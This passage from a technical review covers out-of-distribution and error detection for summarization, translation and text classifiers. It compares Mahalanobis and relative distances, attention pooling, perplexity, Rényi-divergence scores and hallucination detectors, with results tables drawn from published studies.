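AP-OOD's gain on summarization comes mostly from inputs close to the familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance already accepted only 0.2% of chat dialogues and 2.4% of Reddit posts as familiar. But it accepted 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are news like the familiar BBC articles, and AP-OOD cut that to 13%.

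The improvement is much smaller on translation, from 77.1% for perplexity to 70.4%, and a detector that accepts seven unfamiliar sentences in ten isn't much use as a filter. The improvement may be smaller because single sentences have far fewer tokens than news articles, so averaging over them loses less information, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

The summarization gain comes from the attention weights, since changing only $\beta$ from 0 to 0.25 cut the share of unfamiliar texts accepted from 59% to 4%. The $\beta = 0$ version did worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance because it had 256 heads for 1,024 dimensions and learned its directions instead of computing them. Using many heads also helped. A single head with 1,024 queries accepted 30% of unfamiliar texts, while 512 heads with two queries each accepted 3.6%.

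Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD only on familiar text, but they chose $\beta$ and the number of heads by testing on general web text as a stand-in for unfamiliar input, which weakens the comparison. Someone with no such text would have to guess these settings, although any $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2 kept the summarization figure under 19%.

AP-OOD can also train on unfamiliar examples, if available, by treating $\exp(-d^2)$ as the probability that a text is familiar. With 10,000 examples of web text, the share accepted fell to 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for an ordinary classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. In a small test on Pythia-160M, a model that only continues text, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for perplexity and 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, so the result mostly shows that AP-OOD doesn't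 need a separate encoder.

For a batch of 32 inputs, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds, Mahalanobis distance 0.5, and the summarizer's encoder 28. Writing the summaries took 35 seconds, so checking the inputs first adds almost no time and can save all of that. But AP-OOD doesn't show why an input was refused. When Hofmann and colleagues looked at which tokens got the most weight, they found it hard to trace a text's strangeness to any particular ones.

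### Choosing without unfamiliar examples

A team seldom has a representative sample of the unfamiliar text it will meet, so it is hard to defend picking a single layer because it did best on some test set. Using all the layers is safer, and for a fine-tuned encoder with a shared covariance matrix, averaging over tokens and layers is the way to do this with the least computation. Averaging the tokens instead of using the start marker is also reasonable for a classifier, although in the last layer alone it helped on three of the four familiar datasets and slightly hurt on TREC.

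Scoring each layer separately uses more memory. A 768-dimensional covariance matrix takes about 2.4 megabytes in standard precision, so twelve layers need 28 megabytes if the intents share one matrix per layer and about 2.2 gigabytes if each of 77 intents has its own. The larger figure can exceed the size of a small classifier. Sharing the matrices or switching to cosine similarity avoids the problem, but cosine similarity requires storing the reference embeddings of every layer.

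Whether these methods are worth using depends on what kind of unfamiliar text is likely. A bank that needs to detect unplanned banking questions has little to gain from reading the lower layers, judging by the improvements of less than half a point on news categories and CLINC150. The lower layers are much more useful for a service that receives text from new sources. Attention pooling looks worthwhile for long documents that resemble the familiar ones, but is unproven for other kinds of text.

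The ranking of the scores changes so much between datasets that a team should test them on its own data. It can leave a few classes out of training to simulate new topics, and use text from another source to simulate a new style. The text from the other source should be about as long as the familiar text, or the test will favor embeddings that mainly capture length.

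## From 2022: input and output distances in summarization and translation

Models that write text have no classes, so the class-wise distances that work for intent classifiers don't carry over directly. A summarizer picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but fitting one Gaussian per vocabulary entry would describe tokens, not documents. A detector can instead compute how far the input lies from familiar inputs and, once the model has written its answer, how far the answer lies from familiar answers.

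Generating text also leaves more room for error than classifying it, because the output isn't restricted to a fixed list of labels and each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarizer on BBC news and ran it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The model's entire summary of one article, about a man who fled the police by jumping into a creek, was "All images are copyrighted."

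Translation researchers had already tried related ideas. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) estimates translation quality partly from the number of edits separating the source sentence from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and likewise for the translated sentence. In *Wat zei je?* (2020), Xiao, Gomez and Gal fed Dutch sentences to a model built for German. They ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off, and identified the Dutch sentences by how uncertain the model was across the runs. This multiplies the computation for every translation by the number of runs.

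### Two Gaussians and a background

Ren and colleagues used models with two halves, an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output. The input embedding $z$ is the mean of the encoder's last-layer hidden states $h_i$ over the $L$ input tokens, and the output embedding $w$ is the mean of the decoder's last-layer hidden states $g_t$ over the $T$ output tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

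They fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training inputs and another to the embeddings of the matching human-written outputs. For a new text, the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from the input embedding to the first Gaussian, or from the embedding of the model's output to the second.

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, which describes text in general:

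$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = d^2(z) - d_0^2(z)$$

The background for summarization was C4, a large collection of English web pages, and for translation it was ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web. A negative score means that the text looks more like the training data than like general web text.

Web pages don't come with summaries, so Ren and colleagues had the model summarize the background documents and fitted the output background Gaussian to whatever it wrote. This may also sharpen the contrast, since the model's attempts at unfamiliar documents tend to have the flaws that the detector should catch.

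### What the subtraction removes

Plain Mahalanobis distance can miss unfamiliar texts because it adds up contributions from every direction, including those in which familiar and unfamiliar texts don't differ. Suppose the embeddings have 1,001 independent directions, and unfamiliar texts differ from familiar ones only in the last, where they lie five standard deviations from the mean. That adds 25 to their squared distance on average. But the other 1,000 directions contribute about 1,000 to every text's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45 from text to text, which mostly hides the extra 25. A random unfamiliar text would have a larger distance than a random familiar one only about 65% of the time.

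If a background set varies exactly as the reference set does in the first 1,000 directions and five times as widely in the last, subtracting the distance to the background cancels the first 1,000 contributions for each text. In the last direction, a typical unfamiliar text scores 25 − 1 = 24 and a typical familiar one about 1, so the separation is almost perfect. The likelihood ratio that Podolskiy and colleagues tested on intent data uses the same idea, with two language models instead of two Gaussians.

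*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* reports this pattern in a real network. In a classifier of small photographs, unfamiliar images stood out only in the 120 directions with the most variance. The remaining directions contributed about the same amount to the distances of familiar and unfamiliar images. Subtracting the distance to a background, which was the whole training set with class labels ignored, raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. A model without classes can't use this background.

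In the same experiments, subtraction raised the AUROC of pre-trained BERT on CLINC150 from 0.75 to 0.92. It didn't help after BERT was fine-tuned on the intents, when plain distance reached 0.979 and relative distance 0.976. Fine-tuning a classifier apparently removes most of the uninformative directions. Subtraction probably still helps with summarizers because their fine-tuning has no labels to organise the space around.

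### The link to a simple classifier

With two sets of embeddings to hand, it is natural to ask why anyone would bother with Gaussians instead of training a classifier to tell the sets apart. Ren and colleagues tried this too, using logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. The two methods are closely related. If both sets are Gaussian and equally common, Bayes' rule gives

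$$\log\frac{P(\text{background} \mid z)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) + \text{constant}$$

If the two Gaussians also share a covariance matrix, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ cancels, as it did for the softmax, leaving a weighted sum like the one logistic regression learns.

Relative distance keeps a separate covariance matrix for each set, so it can use differences in spread as well as in mean. In the 1,001-direction example, the reference set and the background have the same mean, so no weighted sum can separate them, but relative distance separates them easily. The classifier, however, doesn't assume that either set is Gaussian.

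### Detecting other publishers, forums and chats

For summarization, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a Google model pre-trained for summarizing, on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. They fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 examples. The near inputs were articles from other news publishers, taken from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and from Newsroom, which covers 38 publications. The far inputs were Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues. These labels match the inputs' overlap in words and phrases with the XSUM training data. CNN and Daily Mail articles overlapped almost as much as XSUM's own test articles did, and chats overlapped least.

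The AUROCs were as follows. The consistency score comes from a separate model that judges whether the summary follows from the article.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Forum threads | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
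| Input relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity scores 0.424 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is worse than chance. The model was usually more confident in its summaries of these articles than in those of the BBC articles it had trained on. Averaging perplexity over ten runs with parts of the network switched off raised the score only to 0.497.

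All the distance scores work well enough on the far inputs, so the interesting differences are in the two news columns. There, output distance did better than input distance, by a wide margin for CNN and Daily Mail. Ren and colleagues suggest that a bad summary, such as a repeated phrase or an irrelevant sentence, looks very different from a human-written one, even when the article looks like ordinary news. To use output distance, a system must write the summary before it can decide whether to withhold it.

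The classifier did best on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but its scores barely distinguished near inputs from far ones. Relative distance placed the other publishers between the BBC and the chats. That ordering is more useful to a designer who wants to keep summarizing news from other publishers but refuse chats. News from a different publisher has remained a hard case. In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues tested their attention pooling with the same summarizer and CNN and Daily Mail articles.

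A detector can also show which parts of a document made it look unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time, recomputed the score, and counted any drop as that sentence's contribution. In a news page scraped from the web, the embedded tweets with emojis raised the score, while the article's own sentences lowered it.

### Translation and the legal texts

The translation model was a small English-to-French transformer trained on WMT15, data from a 2015 translation competition. Each Gaussian was fitted to 100,000 sentences. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the nine unfamiliar test sets, along with the average quality of the translations. Quality is measured with BLEURT, a trained metric that scores a translation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human one. Held-out sentences from the familiar data scored 0.67.

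| Test set | Perplexity | Input distance | Input relative distance | Output relative distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.78 |
| News from 2014 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.73 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.64 |
| IT | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.59 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.57 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.55 |
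| Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.49 |

In translation, the input gave slightly better results than the output, with a lead of about two points or less on every set except law. This may be because a translated sentence has to follow its source closely, so the output is less likely to go wrong in a way the input doesn't already reveal, but that is a guess. With plain distance, the output did better on every set except law.

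No score identified the legal texts as unfamiliar. Input relative distance scored 0.389, meaning it usually rated legal sentences as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training data. Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the vocabulary and found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal set also appeared in a sample of the training data. This was the highest share for any test set, above the 45.4% for the held-out sentences. Replacing ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 as the background lowered the input relative distance score to 0.269 but changed most other results only slightly.

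As with the Yelp reviews, refusing the legal texts would have lost good answers, because the model translated them better than any other set, with a quality of 0.78. They counted as unfamiliar only because they came from a different collection. Across the table, sets with a higher relative distance tend to have worse translations, as a designer would want.

### Does distance predict a bad summary?

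Detecting another publisher's articles is only useful if the model summarizes them badly. To check whether it does, Ren and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate the BBC-trained model's summaries from 1 to 5. They took 100 texts from each of four datasets and used the median of three ratings for each summary. These medians averaged about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats.

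They compared scores with ratings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of summary pairs that the score and the raters rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.256 means that about 63% of pairs are ranked in the same order. In the table, a positive number means that the score tends to rank summaries in the same order as the raters.

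| Score | BBC (familiar) | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chats | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Input relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
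| Perplexity and output distance, rank sum | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

With 100 summaries, the correlation between quality and an unrelated score would fall between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 19 cases out of 20. So on BBC articles, output distance (0.053) can't be distinguished from a useless score, while perplexity (0.256) is informative about quality. As the inputs become less familiar, perplexity loses its value and output distance becomes somewhat useful.

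In the last column, which mixes all four datasets, input relative distance reaches 0.336, even though it has almost no relation to quality within three of them. This is possible because the datasets differ so much in average quality. A score that only recognises chats and Reddit stories will rank many bad summaries below good ones without using any information about the individual summaries. The mixture also makes distance scores look better by an amount that depends on the designer's traffic. A service that receives only BBC articles would get the results in the first column.

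The gap between detection and quality prediction was clearest for the classifier. It spotted CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly, but predicted quality over all four datasets worse than any other score in the table. It separates BBC articles from everything else, but the raters thought the summaries of other news were nearly as good as those of BBC articles.

Combining perplexity with distance gave the highest overall figures, though the margin over the consistency score (0.422 against 0.381) is small for a sample of 400. Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to the two scores capturing different kinds of uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the text leaves several continuations open, and distance is high when the model has seen little similar training data.

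Perplexity predicted output quality much better in translation than in summarization. Its tau with BLEURT was 0.309 on held-out familiar sentences and stayed above 0.2 on every unfamiliar set, including the Koran. Over all sets it was 0.286, compared with 0.195 for input relative distance. Combining the two gave 0.361, slightly higher than the 0.336 for COMET, a separate large model trained on human judgements of translations.

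### Adding ranks and refusing the worst

Like GNOME's two distances, perplexity and distance need a common scale before they can be added. Ren and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. One is a linear regression, trained on a tenth of the data to predict an automatic quality score. The other needs no training and adds percentile ranks:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x) + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{distance}}(x), \qquad \mathrm{PR}(x) = 100 \cdot \frac{R(x)}{N}$$

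where $R(x)$ is the text's position when all $N$ texts are sorted by that score, lowest first. Here is an invented example with five articles.

| Article | Perplexity | Relative distance | Rank sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear BBC report | 4 | −150 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 5 |
| Rambling BBC report | 12 | −120 | 100 + 40 = 140 | 2 |
| CNN story | 7 | 40 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 4 |
| Chat | 5 | 300 | 40 + 100 = 140 | 1 |
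| Forum post | 9 | 210 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 2 |

If the system can refuse three of the five articles and uses the rank sum, it refuses the forum post, the chat and the rambling report, and the other two have an average rating of 4.5. With perplexity alone, it would keep the clear report and the chat, for an average of 3. With distance alone, it would keep the two BBC reports, for an average of 3.5.

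Ranks are harder to use in a live system because a text's rank depends on the other texts in the list. A live system receives its inputs one at a time, so it would have to rank each new text against stored scores from earlier texts, and the ranks would drift if new texts stopped resembling the earlier ones.

The example also shows how a quality-against-abstention curve works. The system refuses the highest-scoring texts first, and the curve plots the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share of texts refused. A good score makes the curve rise early, since it removes bad outputs before good ones.

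On the rated summaries, the combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every refusal rate, and output distance beat both perplexity and the consistency score. The differences were modest, with an area under the curve of 0.481 for the regression, 0.474 for output distance and 0.458 for perplexity. The order in which the rank sum refused texts explains most of the gain. It refused Reddit stories and chats early, but almost no news articles from either source until the refusal rate reached 30%.

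On translation, distance alone beat perplexity only when the system refused more than about 65% of sentences. Few translation services could refuse that many, so distance is useful to them mainly as an addition to perplexity. The combined score had an area of 0.647, against 0.627 for perplexity and 0.644 for COMET. It discarded the Koran, the Reddit comments and the subtitles first, and the legal texts last.

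### One bell curve for many kinds of text

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that a single Gaussian is the wrong shape for this kind of data. A translation model's training sentences may form several clusters, and there are no labels for fitting a separate Gaussian to each. Darrin and colleagues saw more than one cluster when they plotted the encoder's hidden states along their main directions of variation.

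The distance can mislead when the reference embeddings form separate clumps with a gap between them. Suppose half of them lie around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), with variance 1 in each direction within a clump. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are no examples, and the overall variance along the first axis is 26. A new text at (0, 0) gets a squared distance of 0, the lowest possible, while a typical familiar text at (5, 0) gets about 0.96. Subtracting the squared distance under a broad background Gaussian with the same mean doesn't fix this. With a background variance of 100, the familiar text scores 0.71 and the new text still scores 0.

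It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The plots show that the clumps exist, but not how many unfamiliar texts fall between them. If gaps were the main problem, the nearest-neighbour score should do much better, since it assumes no shape. In the summarization tests by Ren and colleagues, it did better than plain input distance on CNN and Daily Mail articles (0.887 against 0.651) but worse on the other four datasets. On outputs, it did worse on all five. Ren and colleagues used the 1,000th neighbour, a setting from image experiments, without tuning it, so a smaller number might do better.

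### Other models and languages

Darrin and colleagues also tested plain Mahalanobis distance, without a background, on a wider range of models. For translation, they used the Helsinki models, small open systems that each handle one language pair, and gave them text from a different domain or in a closely related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Some of the outputs for related languages were obvious failures. A Spanish-to-English model given the Catalan for "This is a fish" wrote a long string of the letter a. For dialogue, they fine-tuned a chatbot on one kind of conversation and tested it on others.

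Distance to a single Gaussian is a crude measure, but it recognised unfamiliar text better than the model's own likelihood, which is equivalent to perplexity. Distance had an AUROC of 0.92 for related languages, 0.78 for new domains and 0.84 for new kinds of conversation, compared with 0.78, 0.73 and 0.65 for likelihood. The paper's own method, which uses the model's next-token probabilities, did better than distance in all three settings.

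The effect on translation quality was less encouraging. Darrin and colleagues set each threshold to refuse 20% of familiar sentences and measured BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 based on the word sequences it shares with a human translation.

| Kind of shift | BLEU, familiar / unfamiliar | BLEU, all, no filter | After distance filter | After likelihood filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related language | 60.5 / 18.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 | 59.7 |
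| New domain | 46.9 / 43.3 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 50.9 |

When the unfamiliar sentences were in a related language, refusing distant ones helped because the model translated them very badly. When they came from a new domain, the distance filter refused 63% of them and average quality fell slightly. The model could translate medical and parliamentary text almost as well as its usual sentences, so the result was the same as for legal text. The likelihood filter improved quality in both cases and refused no more sentences than the distance filter, although it is worse at detecting unfamiliar text. Darrin and colleagues had fine-tuned the model further for that comparison, which helped the likelihood filter.

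Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, are more positive about distance. They compared Mahalanobis distance with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, using mBART for translation from English into German and Russian, BART for summarization and T5 for question answering. The unfamiliar inputs included sentences with shuffled words, speech transcripts, Reddit comments and text in another language.

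Distance separated shuffled sentences and transcripts from ordinary input almost perfectly. When the English-to-German model received French, most of the ensembles did worse than guessing because they were overconfident. Distance on the encoder's embeddings did best in that test. In summarization, at least one version of distance did best in every comparison, whether the familiar data was news, emails, film reviews or debates. Distance fell slightly behind only for the English-to-Russian model, on French text and Reddit comments.

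Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a variant that compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions and estimates the covariance matrix in a way that resists outliers. It usually performed worse than the plain version, and it did poorly when XSUM was the familiar set. They report that output quality was much lower on unfamiliar data in every setting. This fits their choice of inputs, since shuffled words and the wrong language would harm any of these models, whereas a new domain may not. They left the question of whether distance can select good outputs to future work. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which gathers uncertainty scores for language models, includes both the plain and the relative distance and gives C4 as an example of background data.

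It is harder to say which languages are unfamiliar to a general-purpose model. Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that follows instructions, to translate into English. They treated German as unfamiliar because BLOOMZ's developers had not deliberately included it in the training data. Distance had an AUROC of 0.66 and likelihood 0.54, both far below the figures for the small specialised models.

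### Hallucinated translations

In translation research, a hallucination is an output detached from its source sentence. It can be fluent but unrelated to the source, or it can repeat a phrase over and over. Hallucinations are rare but damaging, and they also occur on sentences like those in the training data, so measuring how far an input is from that data won't catch them all. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) compared detectors on an annotated collection and found that the best was the translation's log-probability, which the model computes as it generates the text. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) improved on this with a method that measures how much the source sentence contributed to the translation, doubling the accuracy of detecting the most severe cases.

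*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) comes closest to a distance score. While translating, the decoder spreads its attention over the source tokens, and the resulting weights form an attention map. The method measures how much weight would have to move to turn a new translation's map into those of a reference set, and treats an abnormal map as a sign of possible hallucination. This is the same logic as Mahalanobis distance, applied to attention maps instead of embeddings.

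*Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) compared these detectors on two annotated collections. One has 3,415 German-to-English translations, about 8% of them hallucinated. The other covers translation in both directions between English and each of Arabic, German, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and nearly 35% of its translations are hallucinated. The figures are AUROCs.

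| Detector | German to English | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Source contribution | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Attention-map distance | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of source and translation, from a separate model | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| All available detectors combined | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The attention-map distance was the best of the three internal detectors on the first collection and by far the worst on the second. This may be partly because the second collection contains a larger share of fluent but unrelated translations, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. A reference-based score that performs well on one language pair evidently needs testing on others before anyone relies on it.

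The combination works much like the percentile-rank sum. It rescales the scores using their lowest and highest values in a reference set, then adds them. Combining only the three internal detectors gave 0.90 on the ten directions, slightly better than the separate similarity model, even though one of the three was nearly useless there on its own.

Hallucinations are rare, so most warnings would still be false, as with rare out-of-scope requests. At the threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations, the best combination wrongly flagged 17% of sound German-to-English translations, so roughly two in three warnings would be false.

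## From 2022: errors on familiar inputs and scores that add the model's confidence

Ren and colleagues found almost no relation between output distance and summary quality on BBC articles, the kind of text their summarizer had trained on. Similarly, classifiers make many of their mistakes on inputs that look just like their training examples, and a score that measures only how unusual an input is can't detect those mistakes.

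Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 requests. It gets 90 of the 900 familiar ones wrong and 60 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, so its overall error rate is 15%. If a perfect detector refused all 100 unfamiliar requests, the other 900 would still contain 90 errors. The error rate would drop to 10%, and the system would lose 40 right answers.

If distance is unrelated to errors among familiar requests, further refusals leave the error rate at 10%. The detector's AUROC is 1 for detecting unfamiliar requests but only 0.68 for detecting errors. A perfect error detector would cut the error rate to 5.6% after 100 refusals and to zero after 150.

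### Ambiguity and lack of data

Many errors on familiar inputs come from ambiguity. A review that calls a film "something else" could be praise or a complaint. Its words are ordinary and its embedding has many close neighbours, but the classifier is nearly guessing.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty is high for an input unlike anything in the training set and falls once the model has trained on such inputs. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when the same input could reasonably get different labels, and more data doesn't reduce it. A distance score behaves like epistemic uncertainty almost by definition, because once a strange text is added to the reference set, it is no longer far from it.

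Mukhoti and colleagues measure each kind separately. For lack of data, they fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class and compute how dense the reference set is around the new input, which is closely related to Mahalanobis distance. For ambiguity, they use the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, and 97% and 3% give 0.13.

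They tested the two measures on images, with handwritten digits as the familiar set and pictures of clothes as the unfamiliar set. Some of the digits were drawn so that two readings were plausible. Entropy separated these ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but it ranged from low to high for the clothes. Density separated the clothes from the digits, but not the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. When the researchers trained on larger shares of the digits, density rose and entropy stayed roughly the same, as expected from their definitions.

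The density result depended on the network. Two older architectures mapped images of clothes into the same region as images of digits, so the densities of the two groups overlapped. The network that separated them had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization. Spectral normalization helps keep distances between embeddings meaningful by dividing a layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

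A system that computes density and softmax entropy separately still needs a rule for when to refuse. The software library *probly* (2026) implements the method of Mukhoti and colleagues without combining the two scores. For selective prediction, it uses softmax entropy alone to decide which answers to withhold.

### Inputs between two clusters

Class-wise Mahalanobis distance can catch some ambiguous inputs, depending on how far apart the classes are. Suppose two equally common classes are centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with variance 1 in each direction. Familiar inputs have an average squared distance of 2 from their own centre. A request at (0, 0), halfway between the classes, and a request at (5, 5) both have a squared distance of 25 from the nearest centre, so the detector flags both. The softmax probabilities distinguish them, because the top class gets 50% at (0, 0) and practically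 100% at (5, 5).

If the centres move to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the clusters overlap. The request at (0, 0) is still equally likely to belong to either cluster, but its squared distance is now only 1, less than that of a typical familiar input. The single-mean version of the score is even worse, because it gives the halfway point a distance of 0 in both cases.

Mukhoti and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier method that measures distance to class centres. The method can give an ambiguous input between two centres the same score as an input far from every centre. This is a problem when a team is choosing which examples to label next, because labelling ambiguous ones teaches the model little. For selective prediction, the shared score is mostly an advantage, since both kinds of input are likely to produce errors.

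Distance should therefore predict errors better when fine-tuning has separated the classes well than when they overlap, as emotions do. *GCUL* (2026), which studies the classification of short texts by emotion, starts from the observation that errors gather in confused regions of the embedding space. Its method gives ambiguous examples their own class so that the classifier can learn where those regions are.

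Neither score can detect mislabelled test examples. If an annotator marks a glowing review as negative, the review's embedding lies deep inside the positive cluster and the classifier is rightly confident in calling it positive, but the benchmark counts that answer as an error.

### Does filtering improve translations?

A model that writes text has no classes, so ambiguous inputs can't stand out by falling between them. *RAINPROOF*, the 2022 paper by Darrin and colleagues, builds its score from the model's next-token probabilities instead of its embeddings. At each step the model gives a probability $p_i$ to each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. The method measures how far these are from the uniform distribution $u$, in which every token has probability $1/V$, using the Rényi divergence:

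$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, u) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{i=1}^{V}\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{u_i^{\alpha-1}} = \log V + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{i=1}^{V}p_i^{\alpha}$$

The text's score is the average over all output tokens. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 0.88, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.06.

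This formula gives the highest score when the model is most certain. But the paper flags texts with high scores and describes the score as the model's average uncertainty, which doesn't fit the formula. Anyone who uses the method should check on their own data whether high or low scores indicate a problem.

A second version of the score averages the next-token probabilities over the whole output and finds the stored reference output whose average is closest, like a nearest-neighbour score on probabilities. For related languages, the uniform version had an AUROC of 0.95 and the reference version 0.88. The AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.86 for new domains, and 0.79 and 0.86 for new kinds of conversation. Neither version beat Mahalanobis distance in all three cases. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was below both for new domains, but between the two for related languages and new kinds of conversation.

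Darrin and colleagues then checked whether the scores correlated with translation quality, measured by BLEU. A negative correlation is desirable because it means texts with higher scores tend to have worse translations. For the uniform version, the correlation was −0.27 on familiar sentences and −0.38 on unfamiliar ones. For Mahalanobis distance it was −0.05 on both, so distance was nearly unrelated to quality within either group.

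Filtering with the uniform version raised the average BLEU over all the translation tests from 48.1 to 54.8 while refusing 32% of sentences. Filtering by the model's likelihood raised it to 55.3 while refusing 26%. Likelihood was much worse at detecting unfamiliar sentences, catching about 45% of them compared with up to 62% for the uniform version, but filtering by it improved the output at least as much. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance raised the average by 2.2 points while refusing 34%.

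The two goals conflicted most clearly when the reference version was used on new domains, where it had the best AUROC of any score. It rejected 63% of the unfamiliar sentences, and the average BLEU of those it kept fell from 43.3 to 37.4. On average, the model had translated the rejected sentences better than the ones that were kept.

### Where distance does find errors

There is good evidence that distance can predict a text classifier's errors even when the test inputs come from the same source as the training data. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, fine-tuned ELECTRA and a similar model, DeBERTa, on four tasks. Three were classification tasks, which involved deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether a sentence is grammatically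 acceptable (CoLA). The fourth, CoNLL-2003, involved tagging names of people, places and organisations in news text.

The study reports the area under the risk-coverage curve. The curve shows the error rate among the answers accepted so far, as answers are accepted one at a time from most to least certain. If one of five answers is wrong and the score ranks the wrong answer least certain, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, which sum to 0.2. If the score ranks it most certain, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which sum to 2.28. A lower sum is better, but the sum also grows with the size of the test set and the number of errors, so figures are comparable only within a column.

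The table gives results for ELECTRA, averaged over six runs. Dropout averages the probabilities from many passes through the model, each with random parts switched off.

| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | Name tagging, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| Distance with spectral normalization | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
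| Dropout | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |

On all three classification tasks, distance did clearly better than softmax confidence and about as well as methods that take many times the computation. Applying spectral normalization to a single layer near the output helped a little more. On name tagging, distance did worse than confidence, and only the ensemble did clearly better.

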